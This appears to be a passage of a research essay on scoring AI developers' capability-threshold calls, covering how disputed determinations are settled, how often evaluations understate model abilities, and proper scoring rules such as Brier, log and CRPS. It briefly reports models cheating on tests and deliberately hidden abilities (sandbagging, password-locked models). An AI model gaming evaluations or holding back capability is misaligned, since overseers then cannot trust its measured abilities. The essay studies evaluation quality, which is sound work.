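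The April text sets the threshold at progress at least twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI. If the indicator of 1.97 is a fair measure of that, the call stands by a margin of 1.5 per cent. The uncertainty is much larger than the margin. METR's later estimate, for the period up to October, had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If a range of that width surrounds 1.97 and covers 95 per cent of the possibilities, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 47 per cent, assuming a log-normal distribution. The call would stand if refuting it requires a central estimate of at least 2, but it would have no verdict if confirming or refuting it requires clear evidence.

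The July text is harder to meet, so the chance of a crossing cannot be higher than under the April text, and it would be lower if ordinary progress had been slowing. The call is therefore a little better supported, but METR's finding still falls well short of confirming it.

The result is hardest to predict under the February text. If AI caused most of a near-doubling in progress, Anthropic's researchers must have been working several times faster, so a scorer who read the threshold as doubled productivity would mark the August call as refuted. A scorer who read it as overall progress would need a comparison with 2018–2024. METR's November findings could not settle the question because their comparison period starts in March 2024.

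A panel might not settle it either. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. That judgement was not a vote on whether the company had crossed the threshold in July. Suppose seven panellists had put the chance of a crossing at 35, 40, 45, 45, 55, 60 and 65 per cent. A 4 to 3 majority would uphold the call that the threshold had not been crossed, but the average estimate is 49 per cent and one panellist could reverse the result by switching sides.

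| Standard | Verdict on the August call |
|---|---|
| February text, read as researchers' productivity | Probably refuted |
| February text, read as overall progress | Unresolved without a 2018–2024 baseline |
| April text | Stands on the central estimate, but almost evenly balanced |
| July text | Stands, without strong confirmation |
| Vote of the invented panel | Stands by one vote |

The result also depends on which models the scorer counts. Mowshowitz points out that adding unreleased models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

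### Freezing the text

Each entry records the threshold's wording on the day of the call, so the simplest remedy is to settle the call under that wording. But this would not have affected the August call, because Anthropic changed the wording five weeks before it published the report. A registry could require notice by applying a new wording only to calls made at least three months after its publication. The August call would then have been settled under the April wording.

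Freezing the wording has a drawback, because some revisions are improvements. Under a freeze, scorers would have kept arguing over two readings of the February sentence after Anthropic had explained which one it meant. If a developer discovers that its threshold misses a real danger, it should act on the better wording immediately, and the registry should delay only the scoring.

Mowshowitz doubts that developers treat their thresholds as binding. He takes such documents seriously but no longer literally, "in either direction". If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed. He finds the new wording on automated research acceptable, though harder to follow, and acknowledges that companies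 sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule. But he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

Anthropic relaxed one of its rules in October 2024. It replaced its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently with a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. The company had concluded that the abilities described in the original threshold did not justify those safeguards.

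If Mowshowitz is right, a company could score badly on a threshold's exact wording and still make sensible decisions about safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far mostly decided well about what to release. This possible gap between the literal score and the quality of decisions is a reason to score decisions separately. The literal score is still useful because outsiders cannot check a company's unwritten sense of what a threshold means, and they need the written version most when the company's judgement has started to decline.

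### Scoring under both wordings

Another option is to settle each call under both the old and the new text for a year after every revision, to show how much the revision mattered. If all ten of a developer's calls stand under the new wording but three fail under the old, readers can see that the revision removed three errors from the developer's record and decide whether the reasons for the revision were good enough.

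The amount of work grows, however. The August call already has four possible textual verdicts, because one of the three wordings has two readings. A developer would advertise the most favorable verdict, so the registry should decide in advance which one counts toward the main average. The older text is safer, because the developer wrote it when it knew less about the models it would have to judge.

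### Asking a panel

When a threshold depends on judgement, someone independent has to make that judgement. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers are a reasonable start. Reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead, have good reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also elects most of Anthropic's board, must approve the choice. But these reviewers only comment on reports and don't decide whether a determination was correct. The registry should choose its own panel to decide that, and exclude anyone who has already published a verdict.

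The panel would need a precise question, such as "Did any model in use on 15 July meet the threshold as worded on 2 April?" It would also need a rule for how much measurements from October count as evidence about July's models. Each panellist should give a probability before hearing the others, and the registry should publish all the probabilities.

A panel is slow and needs confidential evidence. In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but METR took 52 days to complete its first review, from 6 March to 27 April. Its review of the August report came out 12 weeks after the report did. Experts without inside information can also be far off. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. A panel voting in August on public evidence might have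 confidently upheld the determination.

### Giving partial credit

A registry could also use the panel's average as the outcome in place of a yes-or-no verdict. For the invented panel, the outcome would be 0.49 rather than 0 or 1. A developer that had forecast 40 per cent would score (0.40 − 0.49)² = 0.008, and one that had forecast 5 per cent would score 0.19. This is fairer than a yes-or-no verdict, under which one vote could decide whether the first developer scores 0.16 or 0.36.

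But partial credit rewards vagueness. A forecast of 50 per cent would score almost perfectly here, and a developer could get more such outcomes by writing thresholds that nobody can settle. The developer would also be scored on how well it predicted the panel's opinion, which may differ from the truth. A registry could reduce these problems by giving partial credit only when the panel's average falls between, say, 35 and 65 per cent, and by publishing how often each developer's thresholds produce such cases. A developer with many of them would have poorly drafted thresholds, which it could fix by naming the index, the baseline years and the models that count.

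## How often do evaluations understate what a model can do?

To estimate the probability that a below-threshold call is correct, a developer would ideally start with the base rate at which similar calls have been wrong because evaluators failed to draw out what the model could do. Published re-tests mostly show how far a score rose with better elicitation, but a higher score overturns a call only if it takes the model past the threshold.

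The rise rate is the share of re-tests in which the score goes up, and the size of the rise is how far it goes up. The reversal rate is the share of below-threshold calls that better elicitation would have overturned. A developer needs the reversal rate, which can be low even when most scores go up. Suppose testers re-examine ten below-threshold calls with better elicitation. Eight scores go up, typically by 15 points, and one model crosses its threshold. The rise rate is 80 per cent, but the reversal rate is only 10 per cent.

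### Meta's hacking tests

The best-known case involves models that are now obsolete. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented Meta's security tests for language models. In one test, the model received a whole source file and had to exploit a buffer overflow without room to reason or a chance to run anything. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or the defence against it.

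Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard, because people find such flaws by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. Their Naptime scaffold gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, with up to 16 steps per attempt. In this re-test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's setup without the tools, allowing 20 attempts raised the score only from 0.02 to 0.20, so most of the gain came from the tools and the chance to correct mistakes.

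The jump from 5 to 100 per cent was far from typical, even within this study. Glazunov and Brand tested four models from OpenAI and Google on the buffer overflows and on a harder test of memory corruption, for a total of eight comparisons. On a single attempt, Naptime raised six of the scores and lowered two, and the median change was a gain of between 4 and 5 points out of 100. With 20 attempts, all eight scores rose, by a median of about 25 points. Weaker models gained little on the buffer overflows because they struggled to use the tools. One extra sentence telling the model that it had to exploit a flaw also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72.

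Some of the improvement on the memory test did not come from elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.36 on a single attempt with Naptime. But Glazunov and Brand had also added a more sensitive crash detector, which alone raised the score to 0.32. They then noticed that many of the problems had an unintended easy solution. When they removed it, the model's score over 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

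Stein-Perlman uses this case in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* and argues that Meta was wrong to think its tests ruled out dangerous capabilities, even though the model did not have them. The perfect score came from an OpenAI model, and Glazunov and Brand did not re-test any of Meta's models. They believed that tools like theirs needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work. Every problem in the test contained a flaw that the model could reach in the same way, whereas much of real security research is finding where to look. The case therefore shows a very large elicitation gap but no known reversal.

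### Two tests of AI research

According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman does not give the number of attempts.

Repeated attempts can produce a rise of this size without any hidden ability. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds on 15 per cent of its attempts has about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Stein-Perlman considers the higher figure more realistic, because people who use a model for research can often try repeatedly and pick the best output. That is reasonable if they can recognise the best output quickly, but less so if checking each one takes a day.

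The new score does not seem to have changed a determination. The score appears to be for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google placed below all its capability thresholds in 2025.

The disagreement between METR and Anthropic is harder to interpret. It concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches a solution the model receives at the start, and 1 matches an expert's solution. Anthropic reported an average of 0.24 on four of the tasks in its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman compares this with Anthropic's 0.21 for the previous model, Sonnet 3.6, and the 0.51 METR had obtained from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks.

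The comparison is therefore between two scores for the same model, Sonnet 3.6. It scored more than twice as high in METR's setup as in Anthropic's. That gap of 0.30 was ten times the 0.03 difference between Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had modified the tasks and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the two organisations used different infrastructure. Some of the gap may reflect those differences rather than weak elicitation.

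METR also tested Sonnet 3.7. PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, a machine-written summary, reports that the model matched human experts on some RE-Bench tasks when it had enough time. But METR found no dangerous ability to act autonomously, so Anthropic's determination may have been right even if its score was much too low.

Evaluators can no longer learn much about the best models from RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.97 on a pass-or-fail version of the tasks, so better elicitation could barely raise the score.

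### Larger computing budgets

The most systematic evidence, from 2026, concerns how much computing a test allows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the security company Irregular each re-ran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

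Evaluators had some reason to use smaller compute budgets. Until late 2025, extra compute rarely changed the results, because many models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a mistake. AISI and Irregular found that newer models made better use of the extra compute.

An average attempt with AISI's largest budget cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500, which a developer of leading models can easily afford. An attacker with modest funds could also pay for a few attempts. So if a model crosses a threshold only with the larger budget, the original call was wrong from the start, rather than outdated by a new technique. The call would stand, however, if the entry's resolution criteria had set a smaller budget.

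McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied larger budgets across 12 models and seven sets of tasks. Six of the models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted the five sets that did not involve hacking. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them it learned whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other five it did not. The average gains over the largest budget that evaluators typically use were:

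| Set of tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
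| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

These averages depend heavily on the starting point. The software tests seem to gain almost nothing because evaluators already run them with large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25 per cent. A developer who stopped at 1 million tokens would have greatly understated the model's performance on the test that gains 1.3 points in the table.

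McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and gave it credit if any was correct, so a larger budget could not lower its score. The study therefore cannot provide a meaningful rise rate. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when not told. The gain on FrontierMath is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

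On AISI's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so even those scores are too low. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern, with no plateau, for seven models on two simulated networks.

AISI also converted its hacking results into time horizons, but at an 80 per cent success rate rather than METR's usual 50. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, AISI estimated a rise from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI had earlier said that the longest task in this set was 12 hours.

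If a developer had set its threshold at 8 hours and tested with 2.5 million tokens, the larger budget would have reversed its determination for the best models but not for the one that reached 4 hours. AISI makes a similar point with a hypothetical example in which a model's success rate rises from 5 to 30 per cent, perhaps enough to cross a threshold. Neither AISI nor McFadyen and colleagues checked their results against determinations that developers had actually made, so they provide good evidence of how much measured performance rises but none of how often that rise would reverse a determination.

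We can also learn little about biology from their evidence. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model that plans a laboratory procedure cannot find out whether the procedure works unless someone does the experiment. The lack of improvement on HealthBench fits this explanation, but answering medical questions is a poor proxy for helping someone make a weapon.

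### How close the calls were

Whether an understated score changes a determination depends on how far the score was from the threshold. Some of Sonnet 3.7's results were much closer to their thresholds than others. It solved 23 per cent of 42 harder problems from a software test, where Anthropic had set the threshold at 50 per cent. Better elicitation would have had to more than double the score to reach it.

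On another task, removing near-duplicate entries from a file, the model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, two short of the 20 per cent threshold. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would succeed in four or fewer trials about a quarter of the time, so luck alone could explain the shortfall. On a long virology task, the model scored 69.7 per cent. Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent as grounds for ruling out the dangerous capability and a score above 80 per cent as grounds for ruling it in. An 11-point rise, slightly smaller than the average gain on FrontierMath, would have taken the model above 80 per cent.

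Anthropic based its determinations on many tests, so one changed result might not have reversed any of them. Still, reversals should be much more common among close calls than among easy ones. A rate averaged over all models, most of them far from any threshold, would therefore understate the chance of a reversal for the next leading model.

### Models with a known hidden ability

When a re-test produces a higher score, the model may still be able to do better. Experimenters can avoid this uncertainty by building a model whose abilities they already know. They might train it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then ask a team without the password to bring out the hidden ability. How much of the ability the team recovered would directly measure the quality of its elicitation. METR's test of its sandbagging monitor instead measured whether evaluators can notice that a model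 is holding back.

The most obvious way to recover a hidden ability is to fine-tune the model on examples of the task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work when people can supply the examples, as they can for known security flaws. They argue that it fails for abilities beyond human skill, because people can't write examples of attacks they haven't thought of. Success in recovering planted abilities would therefore be more reassuring about familiar dangers than about new ones.

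Experiments like this cannot be used to estimate a reversal rate, because the experimenters choose the ability and how deeply to hide it. A team that recovers nine out of ten planted abilities has shown that its methods are good, but it still doesn't know how often developers' models contain abilities that the developers' own evaluators missed.

### Why the published cases mislead

Researchers tend to re-test an evaluation when they suspect it was weak, and they have more reason to publish if the score jumps. Glazunov and Brand chose Meta's tests because the setup looked unreasonable to them. Stein-Perlman says that the examples in his post are cherry-picked and that public information does not allow a systematic analysis.

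Selective re-testing and reporting can make serious elicitation gaps look much more common than they are. In a hypothetical set of 100 evaluations, 10 have a serious gap. Researchers re-test the 12 that look weakest, find serious gaps in 6, and write about only those 6. A reader of the literature sees six re-tests, all of which found serious gaps, although only one in ten of the evaluations has one.

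Routine re-testing produces smaller changes. The new version of METR's time horizon test raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by only about half an hour and lowered the estimates for some older models. METR re-measured these models because it had updated its test, not because it suspected the old scores were wrong. This makes them a fairer sample than the famous cases, although METR had little reason to expect a big gap in its own earlier work.

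Other biases hide cases where an evaluation understated what a model can do. Outsiders who discover a gap may be barred from publishing it by a confidentiality agreement, and criminals who get more out of a model than its evaluators did will not announce it. A weak evaluation also can't be spotted if its description leaves out how the testers ran it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that tested language models. Among the full-text papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21 per cent disclosed whether the testers had this feature switched on.

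Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small weaknesses can compound. If a test involves nine independent choices and each preserves 95 per cent of the model's potential, the test as a whole preserves 63 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it preserves 39 per cent. In practice, the choices interact, and a strength in one may compensate for a weakness in another. The audit did not re-run any tests, and it covered academic papers rather than developers' determinations, so it cannot provide an error rate for either.

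Old cases would be a poor guide to newer models even if they were representative. The early models in Glazunov and Brand's study depended on a custom scaffold, whereas developers increasingly train newer ones to use tools themselves. Barnett and Thiergart suggested, with much uncertainty, that this might make elicitation easier. AISI's results suggest the opposite, since newer models gain more from a large budget. The main cause of underestimation may therefore have changed from missing tools to tests that stop too soon.

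### When tests overstate ability

Evaluations can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, sometimes because the model cheats. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on a web research test from 74.72 to 74.01 per cent after better detection found nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. That correction was tiny, but cheating left METR without a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

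Test conditions may also help a model more than real conditions would. Sonnet 3.7 achieved every objective in two of three simulated attacks on networks of 25 to 50 computers. But it used software that handled the low-level steps and did not yet work outside these scenarios, so Anthropic did not treat the result as a sign of immediate harm. In a trial of planning for biological weapons, Anthropic's participants scored 57 per cent on average with the model and 27 per cent without it, but every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

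Results from more realistic tests are mixed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on networks that resemble those of real companies. The systems exploited real flaws in web applications, moved through internal networks and disguised their attacks to get past some defences. But they were far from reliable at carrying out an attack from start to finish. They overlooked hidden ways in, struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in and performed very differently from one attempt to the next.

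This helps explain how a score can be far too low while the call remains correct. Meta's setup underestimated how well GPT-4 Turbo could do on the exercises, but they were so simple that a model could score perfectly without being a capable attacker. That simplicity provided a safety margin, which will shrink as evaluators adopt more realistic tests. An elicitation gap of the same size will then be more likely to reverse a call.

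### Forecasts that were too low

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra describes underestimating AI progress in early 2026. This was a forecasting error, which is different from an evaluation understating what a model can do. Time horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast was 24 hours, to allow for the possibility that progress had sped up.

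Then Opus 4.6 came out in February. Measured in doublings, the increase in time horizon was already more than half of what Cotra had expected for the whole year, which prompted the much higher guess in March. Cotra also pointed out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones, so an agent that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of almost any size.

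Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when METR re-tested it, so none of this shows that evaluators had underestimated it. A better model arrived sooner than the trend suggested. METR's 2025 bound on OpenAI's models was the same kind of forecast.

METR's November measurements came close to the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster should see one outcome in five exceed their 80th percentile, so it isn't clear that the forecast was bad.

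Forecast errors and elicitation errors can be hard to tell apart. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every 8 months. AISI later put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the later estimate as around half the earlier one. Time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted.

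AISI had measured that trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the trend for models from the past year became about 60 per cent steeper. The lower limit had understated the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, which made progress look slower than it was. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 also changed when METR changed its test, falling from 165 days to 131.

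A scorekeeper can separate the two errors by scoring each forecast on the same test and budget the forecaster used, and by re-testing the old models with a larger budget. If the old models do much better, the evaluators underestimated them. If only the new models do better than expected, the forecaster underestimated progress.

### What range the evidence permits

The published evidence does not support any useful range for the reversal rate. The cases involving Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic contain three large gaps and no known reversal. Even if they were a random sample of below-threshold calls, and each re-test was thorough enough to settle the call, zero reversals in three would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as 63 per cent. In fact, critics picked the cases because the gaps were large, and the re-tests were not designed to settle a call.

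The larger studies from 2026 cannot narrow the range because they include no determinations that could be reversed. They justify more doubt about a determination when the model scored close to the threshold, when its performance was still rising as the budget ran out, or when the test closely resembles the real danger. How much more doubt is a matter of judgement. A developer might write 5 or 20 per cent for such a determination, but past cases don't support either number.

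Only re-tests of randomly chosen determinations could measure the unknown rate at which evaluations understate what a model can do. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this rate is below 5 per cent, a registry would need 59 re-tests with no reversals, or 93 with one. At two weeks per re-test, even 59 would take one team more than two years.

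## Which scoring rule suits these calls?

Once a re-test has settled a call, the registry needs a formula to turn the stated probability and the verdict into a score. The squared-error formula used so far is the Brier score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 as a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, or log score, which dates from 1952.

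Let p be the stated probability that the model meets the threshold, and let y be 1 if the call is refuted and 0 if it stands. Then

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the call is refuted, and −ln(1 − p) if it stands

Lower is better for both. Both are also proper. Suppose a developer believes the probability is q but writes down p. Its expected scores are

Brier: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q

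Log: −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so it falls until p reaches q and then rises

Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the registry used the plain distance between p and y, the expected score would be q + p(1 − 2q). Whenever q is below one half, this score is lowest at p = 0, so a developer who believed the probability was 10 per cent would get the best expected score by forecasting zero. Developers would then forecast zero for nearly every below-threshold call.

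The two proper rules differ most at low probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a dangerous capability is 5 per cent and a developer writes 1 per cent. This raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0016, exactly as much as writing 46 per cent when the true chance is 50. Under the log score, the first error raises the expected penalty by about 0.041 and the second by 0.003. Only the log score penalises the first error more heavily, which suits these calls because the developer has understated a serious risk fivefold, while a 4-point error about a coin toss hardly matters.

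### Twenty calls, three of them refuted

Take an invented record of 20 settled below-threshold calls, of which 3 were refuted. One evaluator gave a 5 per cent chance of being wrong every time, and another always said 20 per cent. The first evaluator's scores are

Brier: (3 × 0.95² + 17 × 0.05²)/20 = 0.1375

Log: −(3 ln 0.05 + 17 ln 0.95)/20 = 0.493

The second evaluator has a Brier score of 0.130 and a log score of 0.431. Both are better than the first evaluator's, the Brier score by only about 5 per cent and the log score by about 13 per cent.

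The Brier score can be split into three parts, which help explain the result. Group the calls by the probability the evaluator stated. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its calls that were refuted, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's refuted share and the overall share, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, and it depends only on the outcomes. Then

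Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The overall share is 15 per cent, so uncertainty is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 for every evaluator. The first evaluator was 10 percentage points away from that share, which gives a reliability term, or calibration error, of 0.01. The second was 5 points away, which gives 0.0025. Uncertainty makes up most of both Brier scores, which makes it hard to see that the first evaluator's calibration error is four times the second's. The log score splits in the same way, with calibration errors of 0.070 and 0.008, a ratio of more than eight.

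Neither evaluator shows any ability to tell safe models from dangerous ones. Each gave all 20 models the same number, which doesn't help a reader identify the 3 to worry about. Each evaluator therefore has only one group, whose refuted share equals the overall share, so its resolution is zero.

Three more invented evaluators make the comparison clearer:

| Forecasts | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | Log |
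|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every call | 0.1375 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.493 |
| 20% for every call | 0.130 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.431 |
| 15% for every call | 0.1275 | 0 | 0 | 0.423 |
| 50% for five calls, including all 3 refuted; 2% for the rest | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.0675 | 0.188 |
| 50% for one refuted call; 1% for the rest | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.504 |

The evaluator in the fourth row can tell models apart and scores far better than the others under both rules. The rules rank the last evaluator differently. It recognised one dangerous model but was nearly certain that two other dangerous models were safe. Under the Brier score, it beats all three evaluators who never varied their forecasts. Under the log score, it comes last, because each 1 per cent forecast for a model that proved dangerous adds a penalty of 4.6. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules all rank the perfect forecaster first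 but can rank imperfect ones differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to suit the use.

The split also needs enough calls in each group. The last evaluator's resolution comes almost entirely from a single call. If each of the 20 calls had a different probability, every group would contain one call and be either 0 or 100 per cent refuted, so the resolution would be perfect whatever the evaluator knew. A short list of permitted answers keeps the groups larger.

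### Weighting errors by what they cost

A developer adds safeguards if its estimate is at least some cut-off, t. In the earlier example, adding safeguards meant a loss of 1 unit and releasing a dangerous model without them meant a loss of 20, so the cut-off was 5 per cent. Compared with the best decision in hindsight, the extra loss is then 19 for a missed danger and 1 for unneeded safeguards. Dividing both by 20 gives a loss of 1 − t for a miss and t for a false alarm.

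Every proper score of the usual kind is a sum of these losses over all possible cut-offs, with a weight for each. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, write it as

score = ∫ w(t) × (loss at cut-off t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

The Brier score gives every cut-off the same weight, w(t) = 2. The log score has w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which gives a 5 per cent cut-off about five times as much weight as a 50 per cent one.

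This explains the result for the first two evaluators. Their forecasts of 5 and 20 per cent lead to different decisions only if the cut-off lies between those numbers. At a cut-off of 10 per cent, a developer relying on the first evaluator never adds safeguards and misses 3 dangerous models, for a loss of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. A developer relying on the second always adds them and has 17 false alarms, for a loss of 17 × 0.1 = 1.7. At a cut-off of 18 per cent, the losses are 2.46 with the first evaluator and 3.06 with the second. The second evaluator is the better guide for cut-offs from 5 to 15 per cent, and the first for those from 15 to 20. The log score puts more weight on the lower part of the range from 5 to 20 per cent, so it shows a bigger difference between the two evaluators.

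A registry can choose its own weights. If it decides that safeguards typically cost between 1 and 10 per cent of the harm they might prevent, it can average the loss over cut-offs in that range. The average loss is then 0.088 for the evaluator who always said 5 per cent and 0.047 for the one who always said 20 per cent. The evaluator in the last row of the table, who had two refuted forecasts of 1 per cent, has the highest average loss, at 0.095.

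The band's average loss is not enough on its own, because every forecast above 10 per cent leads to the same decisions within the band. The evaluator who always said 15 per cent ties with the one who always said 20, and both would tie with one who always said 90. A score is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a condition that ensures this, which is that every interval of cut-offs has some weight. Adding the band's average loss to the ordinary Brier score meets this condition. Cut-offs from 1 to 10 per cent then count about six and a half times as much as the others.

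A smoother weighting is also possible. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score AI agents' confidence in their own success with a family of weights proportional to t^(a−1) × (1 − t)^(b−1). Setting a and b to 1 gives the Brier score, and letting both approach 0 gives the log score. With a = 2 and b = 20, the weight peaks at a cut-off of 5 per cent. With the flat band, though, a reader can see which costs the registry had in mind and object to them.

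### Scoring numerical forecasts

Some entries are numerical forecasts, such as METR's worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models in April 2026, which METR set at the 97.5th percentile. A registry could score that bound as a yes-or-no forecast, with a 2.5 per cent chance of the bound being exceeded, but then a bound of 1,000 hours would score just as well if it held.

A quantile score also penalises a bound for being too loose. For the 97.5th percentile, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the bound adds 0.975 to the penalty, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.025. Gneiting and Raftery show that such a score stays proper on any increasing scale, so the registry can measure the gap in doublings instead of hours, which suits a quantity that grows exponentially. If the outcome was GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours, METR's bound was 1.2 doublings too high and scores 0.03.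 A bound of 100 hours would have scored 0.10. If the outcome was instead the 71 hours METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol after excluding attempts that involved cheating, METR's bound scores 2.3. The rule for handling cheating therefore affects the score far more here than the choice of formula.

If a forecaster gives a whole probability distribution, the standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For every possible threshold, it takes the forecaster's probability that the result will be at or below that threshold, computes the Brier score, and adds up the results:

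CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual result y was no higher than x and 0 otherwise. The score is in the same units as the forecast. Suppose the result is 6 hours. A forecaster who thought every value between 4 and 12 hours equally likely scores 1.2 hours. One who spread the probability evenly from 0 to 24 hours scores 3.5 hours. One who gave a single guess of 8 hours scores 2 hours, the difference between the guess and the result.

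The same forecaster can do well by a yes-or-no score and badly by CRPS. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had language models forecast events in a simulated strategy game. Over the longest forecasting period, more capable models did worse by CRPS, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, they did better by the Brier score, with a correlation of 0.45. The reversal also appeared when Merrill and colleagues derived yes-or-no forecasts from the numerical ones. The more capable models raised their highest estimates in response to fast growth, and those estimates were far too high when the growth ended. Raising the highest estimates barely changes the score on a yes-or-no question about a single threshold.

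Time horizons have grown in the same way, so a registry could easily see this pattern. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score. For safeguards, though, the yes-or-no score should usually come first. If the dangerous level is 20 hours, whether a forecaster's high-end estimate was 200 hours or 500 hardly affects the decision, but the difference could dominate CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery describe a version of CRPS that weights the thresholds, which would let a registry concentrate on, say, 10 to 40 hours.

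Scores like these are not much use for judging forecasts of the most extreme outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any distribution there is another with a very different tail and an almost identical expected score. So a good CRPS is no evidence that a forecaster has judged the chance of a sudden leap correctly.

### Entries without a verdict

Many entries will close unsettled because nobody re-tested the model. Counting them as correct calls would reward developers for understating the chance that they are wrong. Raghu and colleagues work through the equivalent problem for AI agents that run out of time before finishing a task. If the evaluator counts every unfinished task as a failure, the best forecast is the chance that the evaluator sees the agent succeed, rather than the chance that it succeeds at all. In the registry, if outsiders re-test a fifth of all calls at random,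 a developer who believes its call has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong would get its best expected score by writing 3 per cent.

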